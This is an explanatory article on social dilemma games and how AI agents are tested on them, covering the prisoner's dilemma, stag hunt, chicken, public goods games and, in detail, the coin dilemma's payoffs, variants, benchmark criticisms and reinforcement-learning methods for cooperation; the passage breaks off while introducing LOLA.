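# Social Dilemma Games as a Test of Cooperation in AI Agents

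## What makes a game a social dilemma?

A social dilemma is a situation in which people are tempted to act in their own interest, but all end up worse off if everyone does. Fishing crews that share one stock face one, as do neighbours who all want a clean street but would each rather leave the sweeping to someone else. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models such situations as games with fixed rules and numerical scores. People have played these games in experiments since 1950, and computer programs have played them in organised tournaments since about 1980. Many of today's players are AI agents, programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it. Researchers record whether an agent cooperates, taking the action that serves the group at some loss or risk to itself, or defects, taking the action that serves itself but harms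 the group.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a game, each player has a set of actions, and each combination of the players' actions gives every player a payoff, a number that represents how much that player wants the outcome. In a one-shot game, all players choose once, at the same time.

The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts. Albert Tucker later supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal: confess while your partner stays silent, and you go free while your partner serves a long sentence. Two confessions bring early parole for both, and two silences bring only token sentences. Silence is the cooperative move here, since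 it helps the other prisoner. The usual numbers are these, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, it earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some other action earns the player more whatever the others do. A player's best response is the strategy that earns it the most given what the others do, and in this game it is always to defect. A player can work this out from its own payoffs alone, without assuming that the other is rational. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual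 defection, which earns each player 1. Both would prefer mutual cooperation, which earns them 3 each (economists call such a change a Pareto improvement), but neither can bring it about alone.

Game theorists name the four payoffs by letter: T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Most writers on repeated play add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 is more than 5. If T were 7, this condition would fail, and two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. A tester who counted cooperative moves would then give that pair a low score even though they did better than steady cooperators.

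### Greed, fear and a clash over where to meet

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that take in images as well as text, formally defines these as games in which the players' rewards are not identical, as they are for teammates, and do not always sum to zero, as they do for opponents in chess.

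*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines a mixed-motive game as a social dilemma if its payoffs satisfy a list of inequalities. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Players must also have a reason to defect. This can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with one (T > R), or fear, when mutual defection is better than being exploited (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both reasons, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear.

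| Game | T | R | P | S | Reason to defect | Nash equilibria in pure actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Greed and fear | Both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Greed | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Fear | Both cooperate, or both defect |

In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and cooperating means swerving. Each wants to drive straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both, so a driver who expects the other to defect should swerve. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by deserting a partner who hunts the stag, but each risks being deserted and catching nothing.

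Expecting the other player to cooperate is a reason to cooperate in the stag hunt but a reason to defect in chicken. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating in the stag hunt yields an expected payoff of 4q and defecting yields 3q + (1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above one half. In chicken, cooperating yields 3q + (1 − q) and defecting yields 4q, so cooperating is better only when q is below one half.

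In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other the boxing. Going together gives 2 to the one whose favourite they choose and 1 to the other, and going separately gives both nothing. Each player is tempted to hold out for their favourite but fears ending up alone. This is a mixed-motive game with two equilibria, but it fails the inequalities above. If yielding counts as cooperation and insisting as defection, the couple miss each other whether both cooperate or both defect, so R equals P. An agent that does badly in such a game may be poor at coordinating without being selfish, and a benchmark that averages scores over mixed-motive games will not distinguish poor coordination from selfishness. Xu and colleagues include a version of the game, *Battle of the Colors*, alongside a stag-hunt-like game and the coin dilemma.

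### More than two players

For larger groups, the standard model is the public goods game. Each of n players may keep an endowment or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor m, and all players receive an equal share, whether or not they contributed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, uses a three-player version whose payoffs correspond to an endowment of 1 and a factor of 1.5.

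Suppose three players each have 1 unit, which they can keep or put in a pot that is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. If all three give, each ends with 1.5. If nobody gives, each keeps 1. If two give and one holds back, the pot of 2 grows to 3, so the givers end with 1 each and the free-rider with 2. Each unit given returns 1.5 units to the group but only half a unit to the giver. The giver therefore loses half a unit however many others give, which makes giving a dominated action. The same conflict arises whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 but less than the number of players, because giving then makes the group richer and the giver poorer. If the multiplier stays the same, the giver's loss grows with the size of the group. In a group of thirty, a giver gets back only a twentieth of a unit.

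### Why repetition changes the answer

In a repeated game, the same players meet for many rounds and can see what everyone did before. A strategy is a rule that assigns a move to every possible history, and defecting in one round can lower a player's payoff in later rounds. The size of that loss depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ).

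Take two players who both use grim trigger: cooperate until the first defection, then defect for good. If a player goes on cooperating, its expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If it defects now, it collects T once and then P in every later round, because the partner never forgives:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

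δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. A defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round. When δ is 1/2, the expected number of later rounds is exactly one, so the gain and loss cancel. Delaying the defection does not help, because the player faces the same comparison in every round. After a defection, the partner will defect forever, so the best response is to defect too. Above the threshold, therefore, grim trigger against grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium, and two entirely selfish players can cooperate throughout.

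Milder punishment deters defection only if future rounds carry more weight. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so an opponent can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds, the opponent earns 5 and then 0, compared with 3 and then 3δ from cooperating in both, so defecting once gives a higher total unless δ is at least 2/3.

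Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. Always defecting is still a best response to a partner who always defects, at any value of δ. The formula also leaves out S, the sucker's payoff, even though a cautious player worries about being exploited. In *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andres (2023) explains that S is missing because the formula assumes each player is certain of the other's cooperative strategy. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, the threshold for these payoffs is 0.6 under Andres's version of the condition. People do seem to take S into account. In Andres's laboratory experiments, they cooperated more when S was higher, whether or not they could talk to each other.

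### Why a known last round undoes it

Suppose both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds. Round ten is then a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, since there are no later rounds to affect, and both players defect. Both can predict this in round nine, and because cooperating then would not change what happens in round ten, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It applies equally to a game of a hundred rounds, and the players do not need to know the exact number, provided that they all know some upper limit.

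Few people play like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. The argument is weak because it assumes so much about what players know. A player in round nine must still be sure that the other will defect at the next opportunity, even after eight rounds of cooperation. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small suspicion that one's partner is playing tit-for-tat can support cooperation until near the end. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) reaches a similar result by assuming instead that a player follows grim trigger with the same probability at every point in the game. Such a player cannot plan to defect only in the last round, because lowering the probability of following grim trigger there lowers it in every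 round. Full cooperation can then continue to the end if the punishment for defecting would last long enough to outweigh the gain.

An AI agent told "You will play ten rounds" faces a different problem from one told "another round may follow," and defection is much easier to defend in the first case. Tewolde and colleagues therefore toss a weighted coin after each round to decide whether to play another.

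### Programs as players

The political scientist Robert Axelrod began the practice of testing programs this way. For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), he recruited entrants, mainly experts in game theory, and ran each entrant's decision rule against every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in the larger contest of 63 strategies described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), although the new entrants had seen the earlier results. Matches in the first contest had a fixed length. For the second, Axelrod drew the lengths from a distribution and did not tell the entrants what they were. The chance of a match ending after each move was 0.00346, so the continuation probability was about 0.997, far above one half.

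A strategy's tournament score depends on its opponents as well as on the strategy itself, and the same is true of an AI agent's score. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63 per cent of the runs. Entries cooperated 75 per cent of the time on average, partly because many entrants had designed their rules to cooperate with strategies like tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues flipped one move in a hundred at random, other entries overtook tit-for-tat. In a field of 272 strategies, the best of the original entries finished sixteenth, and it was not tit-for-tat.

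The agents that researchers test now learn their rules through training, whereas Axelrod's entrants wrote theirs by hand. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program, usually a neural network, that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward it receives as it acts. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. This produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes.

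A language-model agent uses a model trained to predict text. The model receives the rules and the state of play as a written prompt, and software converts its written reply into a move. Its network does not change during the game, so it can learn about its partner only from the history in the prompt.

An AI agent need not compute a best response before it moves. Language models typically sample their answers with some randomness, whereas textbook players choose the action that maximises their expected payoff. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents that sample in a suitable way and learn from their opponents' actions still come close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games. This gives some reason to keep equilibrium as a benchmark, but it doesn't imply that the agents will cooperate, because permanent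 defection is also an equilibrium.

### From a single move to a course of action

On each turn, Axelrod's programs returned a 0 for cooperation or a 1 for defection. Most real cooperation is spread over many actions. A fishing crew, for example, spares the stock through months of small decisions about where to go and when to stop. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of a whole policy rather than a single action, and they call games with this structure sequential social dilemmas.

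"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" gives two example games. In one of them, *Gathering*, two agents move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a delay. Either agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from play for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only use is to keep the other agent from collecting apples. An aggressive policy that fires often counts as defection, and a peaceful one counts as cooperation. Since firing is a matter of degree, the paper's general definition sets two cut-off points on a behavioural measure such as how often an agent fires, and a policy that falls between them is neither.

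To test whether *Gathering* is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues trained agents under different conditions. They treated policies learned where apples were plentiful or conflict did little harm as cooperators, and policies learned where apples were scarce and conflict did more harm as defectors. They then matched these policies against one another for whole episodes and averaged the rewards. Two cooperators together give an estimate of R, two defectors give P, and a mixed pair gives S and T. The game is a social dilemma if these four values satisfy the required inequalities. When *Gathering* met them, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

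Their other game, *Wolfpack*, has two wolves hunting one prey, with a larger reward if both are close by at the capture. It too can yield a prisoner's dilemma, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in *Gathering* and less in *Wolfpack*. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to learning difficulty, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. A two-by-two payoff matrix doesn't include this difficulty. It also makes scores harder to interpret, because an agent that never cooperates in a sequential game may not have learned how.

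Researchers still build test suites of social dilemma games, such as *SocialJax* (2025). The coin dilemma is one of the smallest of these games. It is played on a grid, and players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

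## How does the coin dilemma work?

The coin dilemma is a game in which two players collect coins on a grid, and each coin's colour shows which player it belongs to. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced it as *Coins* in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. They wanted agents that could do what tit-for-tat does in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a game where cooperating takes a series of actions. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) call it the Coin Game in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* and describe it as a higher-dimensional alternative to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since an agent must take in the whole board, not only the last pair of moves.

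### The rules

Two players, Red and Blue, move on a five-by-five board. On every step, both choose at the same time to go up, down, left or right. Both see the whole board, which holds at most one coin. When there is no coin, a new one appears with probability 0.1 on each step, on a random square and in a random colour. A player picks up a coin by moving onto its square.

A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of any colour. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. For example, if Red takes a red coin, Red gains 1 point and Blue's score doesn't change. If Blue takes it, Blue gains 1 point and Red loses 2. Red is therefore 3 points better off taking the coin than letting Blue take it.

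After each step, the game continues with probability 0.998, so it lasts 500 steps on average. The agents can't reason backwards from the last step because they don't know when it will come.

Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise the two players' combined score. A coin adds 1 to that score if the player of the same colour takes it and subtracts 1 if the other player does, so cooperating means collecting only coins of one's own colour.

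### The dilemma in one coin

The coin dilemma's payoffs, unlike those of *Gathering*, follow directly from the rules under three simplifying assumptions: half the coins are red and half blue, each player wins half of the coins that both go for, and the number of coins is the same however the two play. A cooperator takes only coins of its own colour, while a grabber takes every coin it can. The average payoffs per coin are as follows.

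Two cooperators each collect the half of the coins that are theirs and lose nothing, so each earns 1/2.

If both players grab coins of either colour, each collects half of all coines and gains 1/2 point per coin, averaged over all coins. The rival collects the other half. Half of those, or a quarter of all coins, are the player's own colour, and the player loses 2 points for each. This loss also averages 1/2 point per coin, so the player's net score is 0.

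A grabber playing against a cooperator collects all the coins of its own colour, because the cooperator leaves them alone, and half the coins of the cooperator's colour. It earns an average of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of a point per coin. The cooperator collects a quarter of all coins and loses 2 points on another quarter, so it averages 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4.

| | Other takes only its own colour | Other takes every coin |
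|---|---|---|
| **You take only your own colour** | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/4, 3/4 |
| **You take every coin** | 3/4, −1/4 | 0, 0 |

In the previous section's notation, T = 3/4, R = 1/2, P = 0 and S = −1/4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S and 2R (1) is greater than T + S (1/2). It is unusually regular because switching from cooperating to grabbing raises a player's payoff by 1/4 and lowers the other player's by 3/4, whatever the other player does.

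If the players treat each coin as one round, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the chance of another coin is at least

(T − R)/(T − P) = (3/4 − 1/2)/(3/4 − 0) = 1/3.

The same threshold holds for tit-for-tat, since a player who defects once gains 1/4 now and loses 3/4 in the next round. This threshold is lower than the one either strategy required with the usual payoffs, so in theory the coin dilemma is a fairly easy test.

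Cooperation is harder to sustain in actual play than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that players choose a policy before they know the coin's colour, and a real player sees the colour first. Suppose Blue stands next to a red coin that Red cannot reach in time. Taking it earns Blue a full point, but if Red responds by taking coins of either colour from then on, Blue loses 1/2 point on average for every later coin. Blue does better to leave the coin only if it expects at least two more, which requires at least a 2/3 chance that each coin is followed by another.

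The original game exceeds both thresholds. A new coin takes about ten steps to appear, and two random squares on the board are 3.2 steps apart on average, so roughly thirteen steps pass between one coin and the next. The chance that the game lasts that long is 0.998¹³, or about 0.97. However, reinforcement-learning agents usually also discount future rewards, giving less weight to a reward the later it comes. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained theirs with a discount of 0.98 per step, so a point thirteen steps away counts as only about 0.77 of a point now. Such an agent therefore has a much weaker reason to cooperate than the length of the game alone would give it.

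### Speed and skill

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained cooperators by rewarding each agent for both players' points, and grabbers by rewarding each agent for only its own. They then averaged the scores over 1,000 fixed-length games for each pairing. Two cooperators scored 68 points each, and two grabbers scored 2 each. When a grabber played a cooperator, the grabber scored 109 and the cooperator scored −56.

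These totals provide a check on the simplifications. Two cooperators who earn 68 each have collected 136 coins between them. If the colours were equally common in the mixed pairing and the grabber got all the coins of its own colour, the two scores imply that each colour again supplied about 68 coins, so the number of coins hardly changed. They also imply that the grabber took about 41 of the cooperator's coins. The assumption of an even split was therefore wrong, since the grabber won about three-fifths of the contested coins. One possible reason is that grabbers learn by racing rivals to every coin, while cooperators learn in games where nobody contests theirs. With these payoffs, the threshold for grim trigger rises slightly, to 41/107, or 0.38.

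The supply stayed steady because players on this board spend most of their time waiting for a coin. Walking time matters more where a new coin appears as soon as the last one is taken. Two cooperators leave each coin for its owner, who may have to walk from the far corner, while two grabbers let the nearer player take it. Grabbing then makes coins turn over faster as well as redistributing them. If a lone grabber made coins turn over a fifth faster, it would earn 0.9 instead of 0.75 in the time two cooperators need to collect one coin.

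A difference in skill can remove the dilemma. Suppose one player wins a share s of all coins when both grab. Per coin, it gains an average of s from its own pickups and loses 1 − s from the other player's, for a net score of 2s − 1. When s is 3/4, the net score is 1/2, the same as under mutual cooperation. A player who wins more than three-quarters of the races therefore scores more when both grab than when both cooperate, so the slower player can't induce it to cooperate by threatening to grab too. A tester who pairs a strong agent with a weak one may have left the strong one with no selfish reason to cooperate, however long the game lasts.

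### Counting coins by colour

Let o₁ and o₂ be the numbers of own-colour coins that the two players pick up, and x₁ and x₂ the numbers of coins that each takes from the other. Their scores are

Player 1: o₁ + x₁ − 2x₂
Player 2: o₂ + x₂ − 2x₁

Adding the two lines gives

Combined score = (o₁ + o₂) − (x₁ + x₂).

The combined score is the number of own-colour pickups minus the number of other-colour pickups, regardless of the players' skill or the mix of colours. Two players who ignore colour pick up, on average, as many coins of the other player's colour as of their own, so their average score is zero however fast they are.

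A combined score of zero can therefore come from very different pairs, as these invented examples show:

| Pair | Own-colour pickups | Other-colour pickups | Combined score | Own-colour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents that never reach a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Two agents that blunder into coins | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Two skilled grabbers | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50% |
| Two slow cooperators | 8 | 0 | 8 | 100% |
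| Skilled grabber and cooperator | 90 | 30 | 60 | 75% |

The last two rows show that a positive score doesn't prove cooperation. If one agent takes the other's coins and the other lets it, the pair can score far more in total than two cooperative agents that are slow to find coins.

Researchers therefore usually report the own-colour rate, the share of an agent's pickups that are its own colour. If a pair's overall rate is r, its combined score averages 2r − 1 points per coin, so a rate of 80 per cent gives 0.6 points, compared with 1 for full cooperation. An agent that ignores colour will have a rate of about 50 per cent, and a rate near zero would mean that it was seeking out the other player's coins.

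The rate also has a weakness, because it depends on the partner. Under the simplifications above, a grabber playing another grabber has a rate of 50 per cent. Against a cooperator, the same grabber collects two coins of its own colour for every one of the cooperator's, so its rate rises to 67 per cent without any change in its policy. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament, the reconstructed figure is about 62 per cent. A rate in the sixties is therefore some evidence of restraint in self-play, where an agent plays a copy of itself, but not when the partner always cooperates.

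A rate also doesn't show how many coins a player collected. The clumsy pair and the skilled grabbers in the table both have a rate of 50 per cent. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with chat models, which collected too few coins to show much cooperation or defection. A usable report gives the number of coins of each colour that each player collected.

### One name, several games

Later researchers kept the payoffs of +1 and −2 but changed most of the other rules. In Foerster and colleagues' version, a new coin of random colour appears as soon as a player takes the previous one. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, shrink the board to three by three and make the colours alternate. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, also use a three-by-three board, but a player who walks off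 one edge comes back on the opposite side, and each coin is replaced by one of the same colour. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) returns to the larger board and lets a coin appear on any empty square with probability 0.005 per step, regardless of what is on the other squares. *D3C* (2020) uses the same board size, spawning probability and game length under the name "Coin Dilemma".

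| Version | Board | How coins appear | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | 5×5 | One at a time, random colour, after a random wait | Speed has little effect on supply |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3×3 | One at a time, alternating colours, at once | Faster collection brings more coins |
| Khan and colleagues | 3×3, joined edges | Same colour as the coin just taken, on the next step | Neither colour can block the other |
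| *D3C* | 5×5 | At random throughout 500 steps | Supply hardly depends on the players |

With only one coin on the board, a cooperator depends on its partner's competence. If the coin is red and Red never fetches it, no blue coin can appear, and a cooperative Blue waits and earns nothing. Blue can get new coins to appear only by taking Red's coin. An agent may defect because its partner is idle, and a tester who looks only at pickups will mistake this for greed. A board with one coin of each colour avoids this problem and lets two cooperators work at the same time.

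Random spawning also avoids it, and most closely matches the assumption of a fixed number of coins. Two perfect cooperators can expect to collect about 50 coins between them over 500 steps, according to *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Unclaimed coins accumulate, so even a slow agent usually has one of its own to walk to.

Agents travel farther to reach coins on a larger board. When the edges don't wrap around, two random squares are on average 1.8 steps apart on a three-by-three board, 3.2 on a five-by-five and just over 5 on an eight-by-eight. Agents on a larger board must plan further ahead and collect fewer coins in the same time, so a rate based on one short game is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues report that a cooperator on their small board can earn at most a third of a point per step. At that rate the pair collects a coin every step and a half, compared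 with about one every thirteen steps in the original, so raw scores from the two versions cannot be compared. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* offers no numerical comparison with Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents because its experiments used a new implementation of the game.

The rule for ties also affects the payoffs. Zhao and colleagues let both players collect a coin that they reach together, as do Khan and colleagues. The owner then gains 1 and loses 2, for a net loss of 1, while the other player gains 1. If the coin went to one of the two at random, the owner would lose half a point on average. Zhao and colleagues report that splitting the coin gave very similar results in earlier experiments. A more serious problem was a bug in the code behind Foerster and colleagues' experiments, which awarded every tie to the red agent. This gave one player an advantage in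 every close race, and the dilemma described above depends on races being roughly even. According to Zhao and colleagues, bugs of this sort make the original results irreproducible.

The game extends to three players with three colours. Under the same simplifications, three cooperators earn 1/3 each per coin. Three grabbers each collect a third of the coins, but two-thirds of these belong to someone else, so each player ends with −1/9. This is worse than doing nothing, whereas two grabbers each end with zero. A lone grabber earns 2/3 and its two victims lose 1/6 each, which raises the threshold for grim trigger from 1/3 to 3/7. Unlike contributors to a public goods game, the victims can punish the offender alone, because colour lets them take only its coins.

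### What the grid adds and takes away

In a matrix game such as the prisoner's dilemma, the actions are labelled "cooperate" and "defect", whereas on the grid, as in *Gathering*, cooperation takes many steps. An agent has to notice a coin, recognise its colour, and walk towards it or turn away. It can also take only some of the other player's coins. Unlike in *Gathering*, a tester can classify a pickup without an arbitrary cut-off.

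One of Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments shows how hard it is to judge a partner from its movements. They built a version of grim trigger that compared each step its partner took with the step its own cooperative policy would have taken, and switched permanently to grabbing at the first difference. Two such agents earned 2 points each, no more than two grabbers earned. There are usually several equally short routes to a coin, so an agent that went up and then left counted as defecting if its partner's policy would have gone left and then up. Lerer and Peysakhovich's own strategy evaluates a step by how many points it is likely to gain the partner, so it ignores harmless detours.

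The coin dilemma can't be analyzed as exactly as a matrix game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues can write each player's expected return as a formula in the two players' policies. In the coin dilemma, where agents use neural networks to play on a grid, they have to estimate it from sample games. The payoffs derived earlier apply to two extreme policies, and most trained agents follow neither.

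The game also tests a narrow kind of cooperation. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone, and they never have to help each other, divide up a task or agree on a plan. Each player's cooperative policy works equally well with any cooperative partner, so they avoid the coordination problem of the battle of the sexes. Both players can also see everything that happens. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, designed another game, *Fishery*, in which they can't. Two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake, and young fish mature as they swim across. Neither agent can see whether the other has spared the young fish, so it has to infer this from its own catch.

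### Criticism of the game as a benchmark

The fullest published criticism comes from Khan and colleagues, who study opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence what its partner learns. They object that the game requires less memory than it appears to. Lerer and Peysakhovich had argued that agents without memory cannot maintain cooperation, because the board contains no information about past behaviour. Khan and colleagues found that their board often does contain such information, so an agent can spot a recent defection without remembering anything. If both players and a coin occupy one square, then almost certainly both players went for the same coin and its replacement landed on top of them. The only other explanation is that both players and the coin started there, which has a probability of 0.12 per cent.

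Their experiments support this. Facing partners that were still learning, an agent with no memory scored 5.44 points per episode, and one with memory of the current and earlier episodes scored 4.63. Both exploited their partners, who finished well below zero. This is good evidence that a high score in this game does not require memory, but it does not show whether two agents without memory could keep cooperating with each other. The clue also depends on the small board and the instant replacement of coins. On a three-by-three board, a new coin lands on a given square one time in nine. On the original board, it does so one time in twenty-five, and the players have usually moved on before the coin appears.

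Khan and colleagues also found that a practised agent could collect the coins so quickly that a beginner had no chance to learn. Lerer and Peysakhovich had seen a milder effect, with beginners learning much more slowly when paired with agents trained to grab coins. An agent can then appear to have shaped its partner's behaviour when it has only kept its partner from getting coins. Khan and colleagues propose checking first that a beginner can learn to collect coins against a trained opponent. In their tests, a beginner could do so once they redrew the board so that the learner was always at the centre. The problem is smaller for agents that have finished training, though a fast opponent may still leave too few coins to judge the other player by.

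They also use a more demanding game, *IPD in the Matrix*, in which each agent sees only part of an eight-by-eight grid. Agents gather tokens marked "cooperate" or "defect" and then play a prisoner's dilemma. The mix of tokens an agent holds sets its chance of cooperating, so one "cooperate" and three "defect" tokens give 25 per cent. Memory did help in this game, where the agent with it earned 22.44 points per episode, compared with 16.16 for the agent without it. But the tokens are again labelled, so an agent no longer has to work out from the consequences which of its actions would harm the other player.

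## How do agents trained by reinforcement learning come to cooperate or defect?

Two agents that each learn the coin dilemma by maximising their own points end up taking coins of both colours, although both would score more if they held back. This happens because each agent treats the other as a fixed part of the environment while improving its own policy. Foerster and colleagues call such an agent a naive learner.

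### Why independent learners grab every coin

Let θ₁ be the numbers in agent 1's neural network that determine its policy, and θ₂ those of agent 2. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the total reward agent 1 can expect when the two policies meet. After each batch of games, a naive learner changes its own numbers by

Δθ₁ = α∇₁V₁,

where α is the size of the step and ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, the direction of change in θ₁ that raises V₁ fastest while θ₂ stays still.

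Early in training, both agents move at random and sometimes step on a coin. A coin of any colour earns a point immediately, so the update makes moves towards all coins more likely. When an agent takes its partner's coin, the partner loses 2 points, but that loss isn't part of the taker's reward. Each agent does lose points when its partner takes its coins, but a partner moving at random does this about equally often whatever the agent did before, so the agent doesn't learn to connect taking its partner's coins with losing its own.

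A small model shows how much retaliation it would take to create that link. Treat each coin as one round, and let Blue grab with probability b in every round. Red grabs with probability u if Blue held back in the previous round, and with probability v if Blue grabbed. In the previous section's payoffs, grabbing gains the grabber 1/4 and costs the other player 3/4, so the average scores per coin are

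Blue: 1/2 + b/4 − (3/4)[u + (v − u)b]
Red: 1/2 + (1/4)[u + (v − u)b] − (3/4)b

As b rises, Blue's score changes at the rate 1/4 − (3/4)(v − u). Blue learns to grab less only if v − u is more than 1/3, that is, if grabbing raises Red's chance of grabbing next time by more than 1/3. An untrained Red behaves the same way whether or not Blue grabbed, so v − u is zero and Blue learns to grab more.

Red's own learning isn't directed at widening the difference. Red's score rises at a rate of (1 − b)/4 as u increases and b/4 as v increases. Both rates are positive, so Red learns to grab whether Blue held back or grabbed. Once both agents grab, neither can gain by stopping alone, so further training doesn't change their behaviour. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, naive learners collected coins of both colours indiscriminately. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gave each agent −1 a round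 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, they averaged −1.98 a round.

The model also implies that a naive learner would learn not to defect if its partner already retaliated against defection. Two naive learners fail to learn this from each other because neither already retaliates.

### Reciprocity built by hand

Lerer and Peysakhovich solved this by building the retaliating partner, using a rule for switching between the cooperative and selfish policies described in the previous section. Their tit-for-tat agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by defecting. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for long enough to cancel the gain, then returns to cooperation.

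Peysakhovich and Lerer judge such agents by three measures. Self-match is an agent's score against its own copy. Safety is its score against a defector, minus what a defector would have earned in its place. The incentive to cooperate is what a partner earns by cooperating with the agent, minus what it earns by defecting. The coin scores reported earlier for trained cooperators and grabbers give these values:

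| Policy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always grab | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Ideal tit-for-tat in a long game | 68 | About 0 | About 66 |

The last row is a target, calculated on the assumption that the agent detects defection at once and without error. Real agents must infer it from a partner's movements, and in some games they can't see the partner at all. For these games Peysakhovich and Lerer designed consequentialist conditional cooperation, in which an agent looks only at its own score. It plays the cooperative policy while its average reward stays above

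T = (1 − λ)ρ_CC + λρ_CD

and the selfish policy otherwise. Here ρ_CC is the average reward when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is the average reward of a cooperator facing a defector, and λ sets how lenient the agent is. With the coin dilemma's per-coin payoffs of 1/2 and −1/4 and a λ of 0.05, the threshold would be about 0.46. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in the long run, a partner does better by cooperating with such an agent than by defecting. A partner that has defected can also speed up the return to cooperation by giving the agent extra reward.

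They tested the rule in *Fishery* and in a version of the video game Pong with the coin dilemma's payoffs, where a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. The rule worked in both. They then made the loss rare but large, keeping its average the same. In short games of this kind, defectors could exploit the score-watching agents before the losses occurred, but they couldn't exploit the earlier tit-for-tat agents, which evaluate the partner's actions. Foerster and colleagues object that the programmer builds reciprocity into the tit-for-tat agents, which limits how far the method generalises.

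### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues wanted reciprocity to come out of learning itself. Their method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), has agent 1 maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its expected reward after the partner's next update. For a small update, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.

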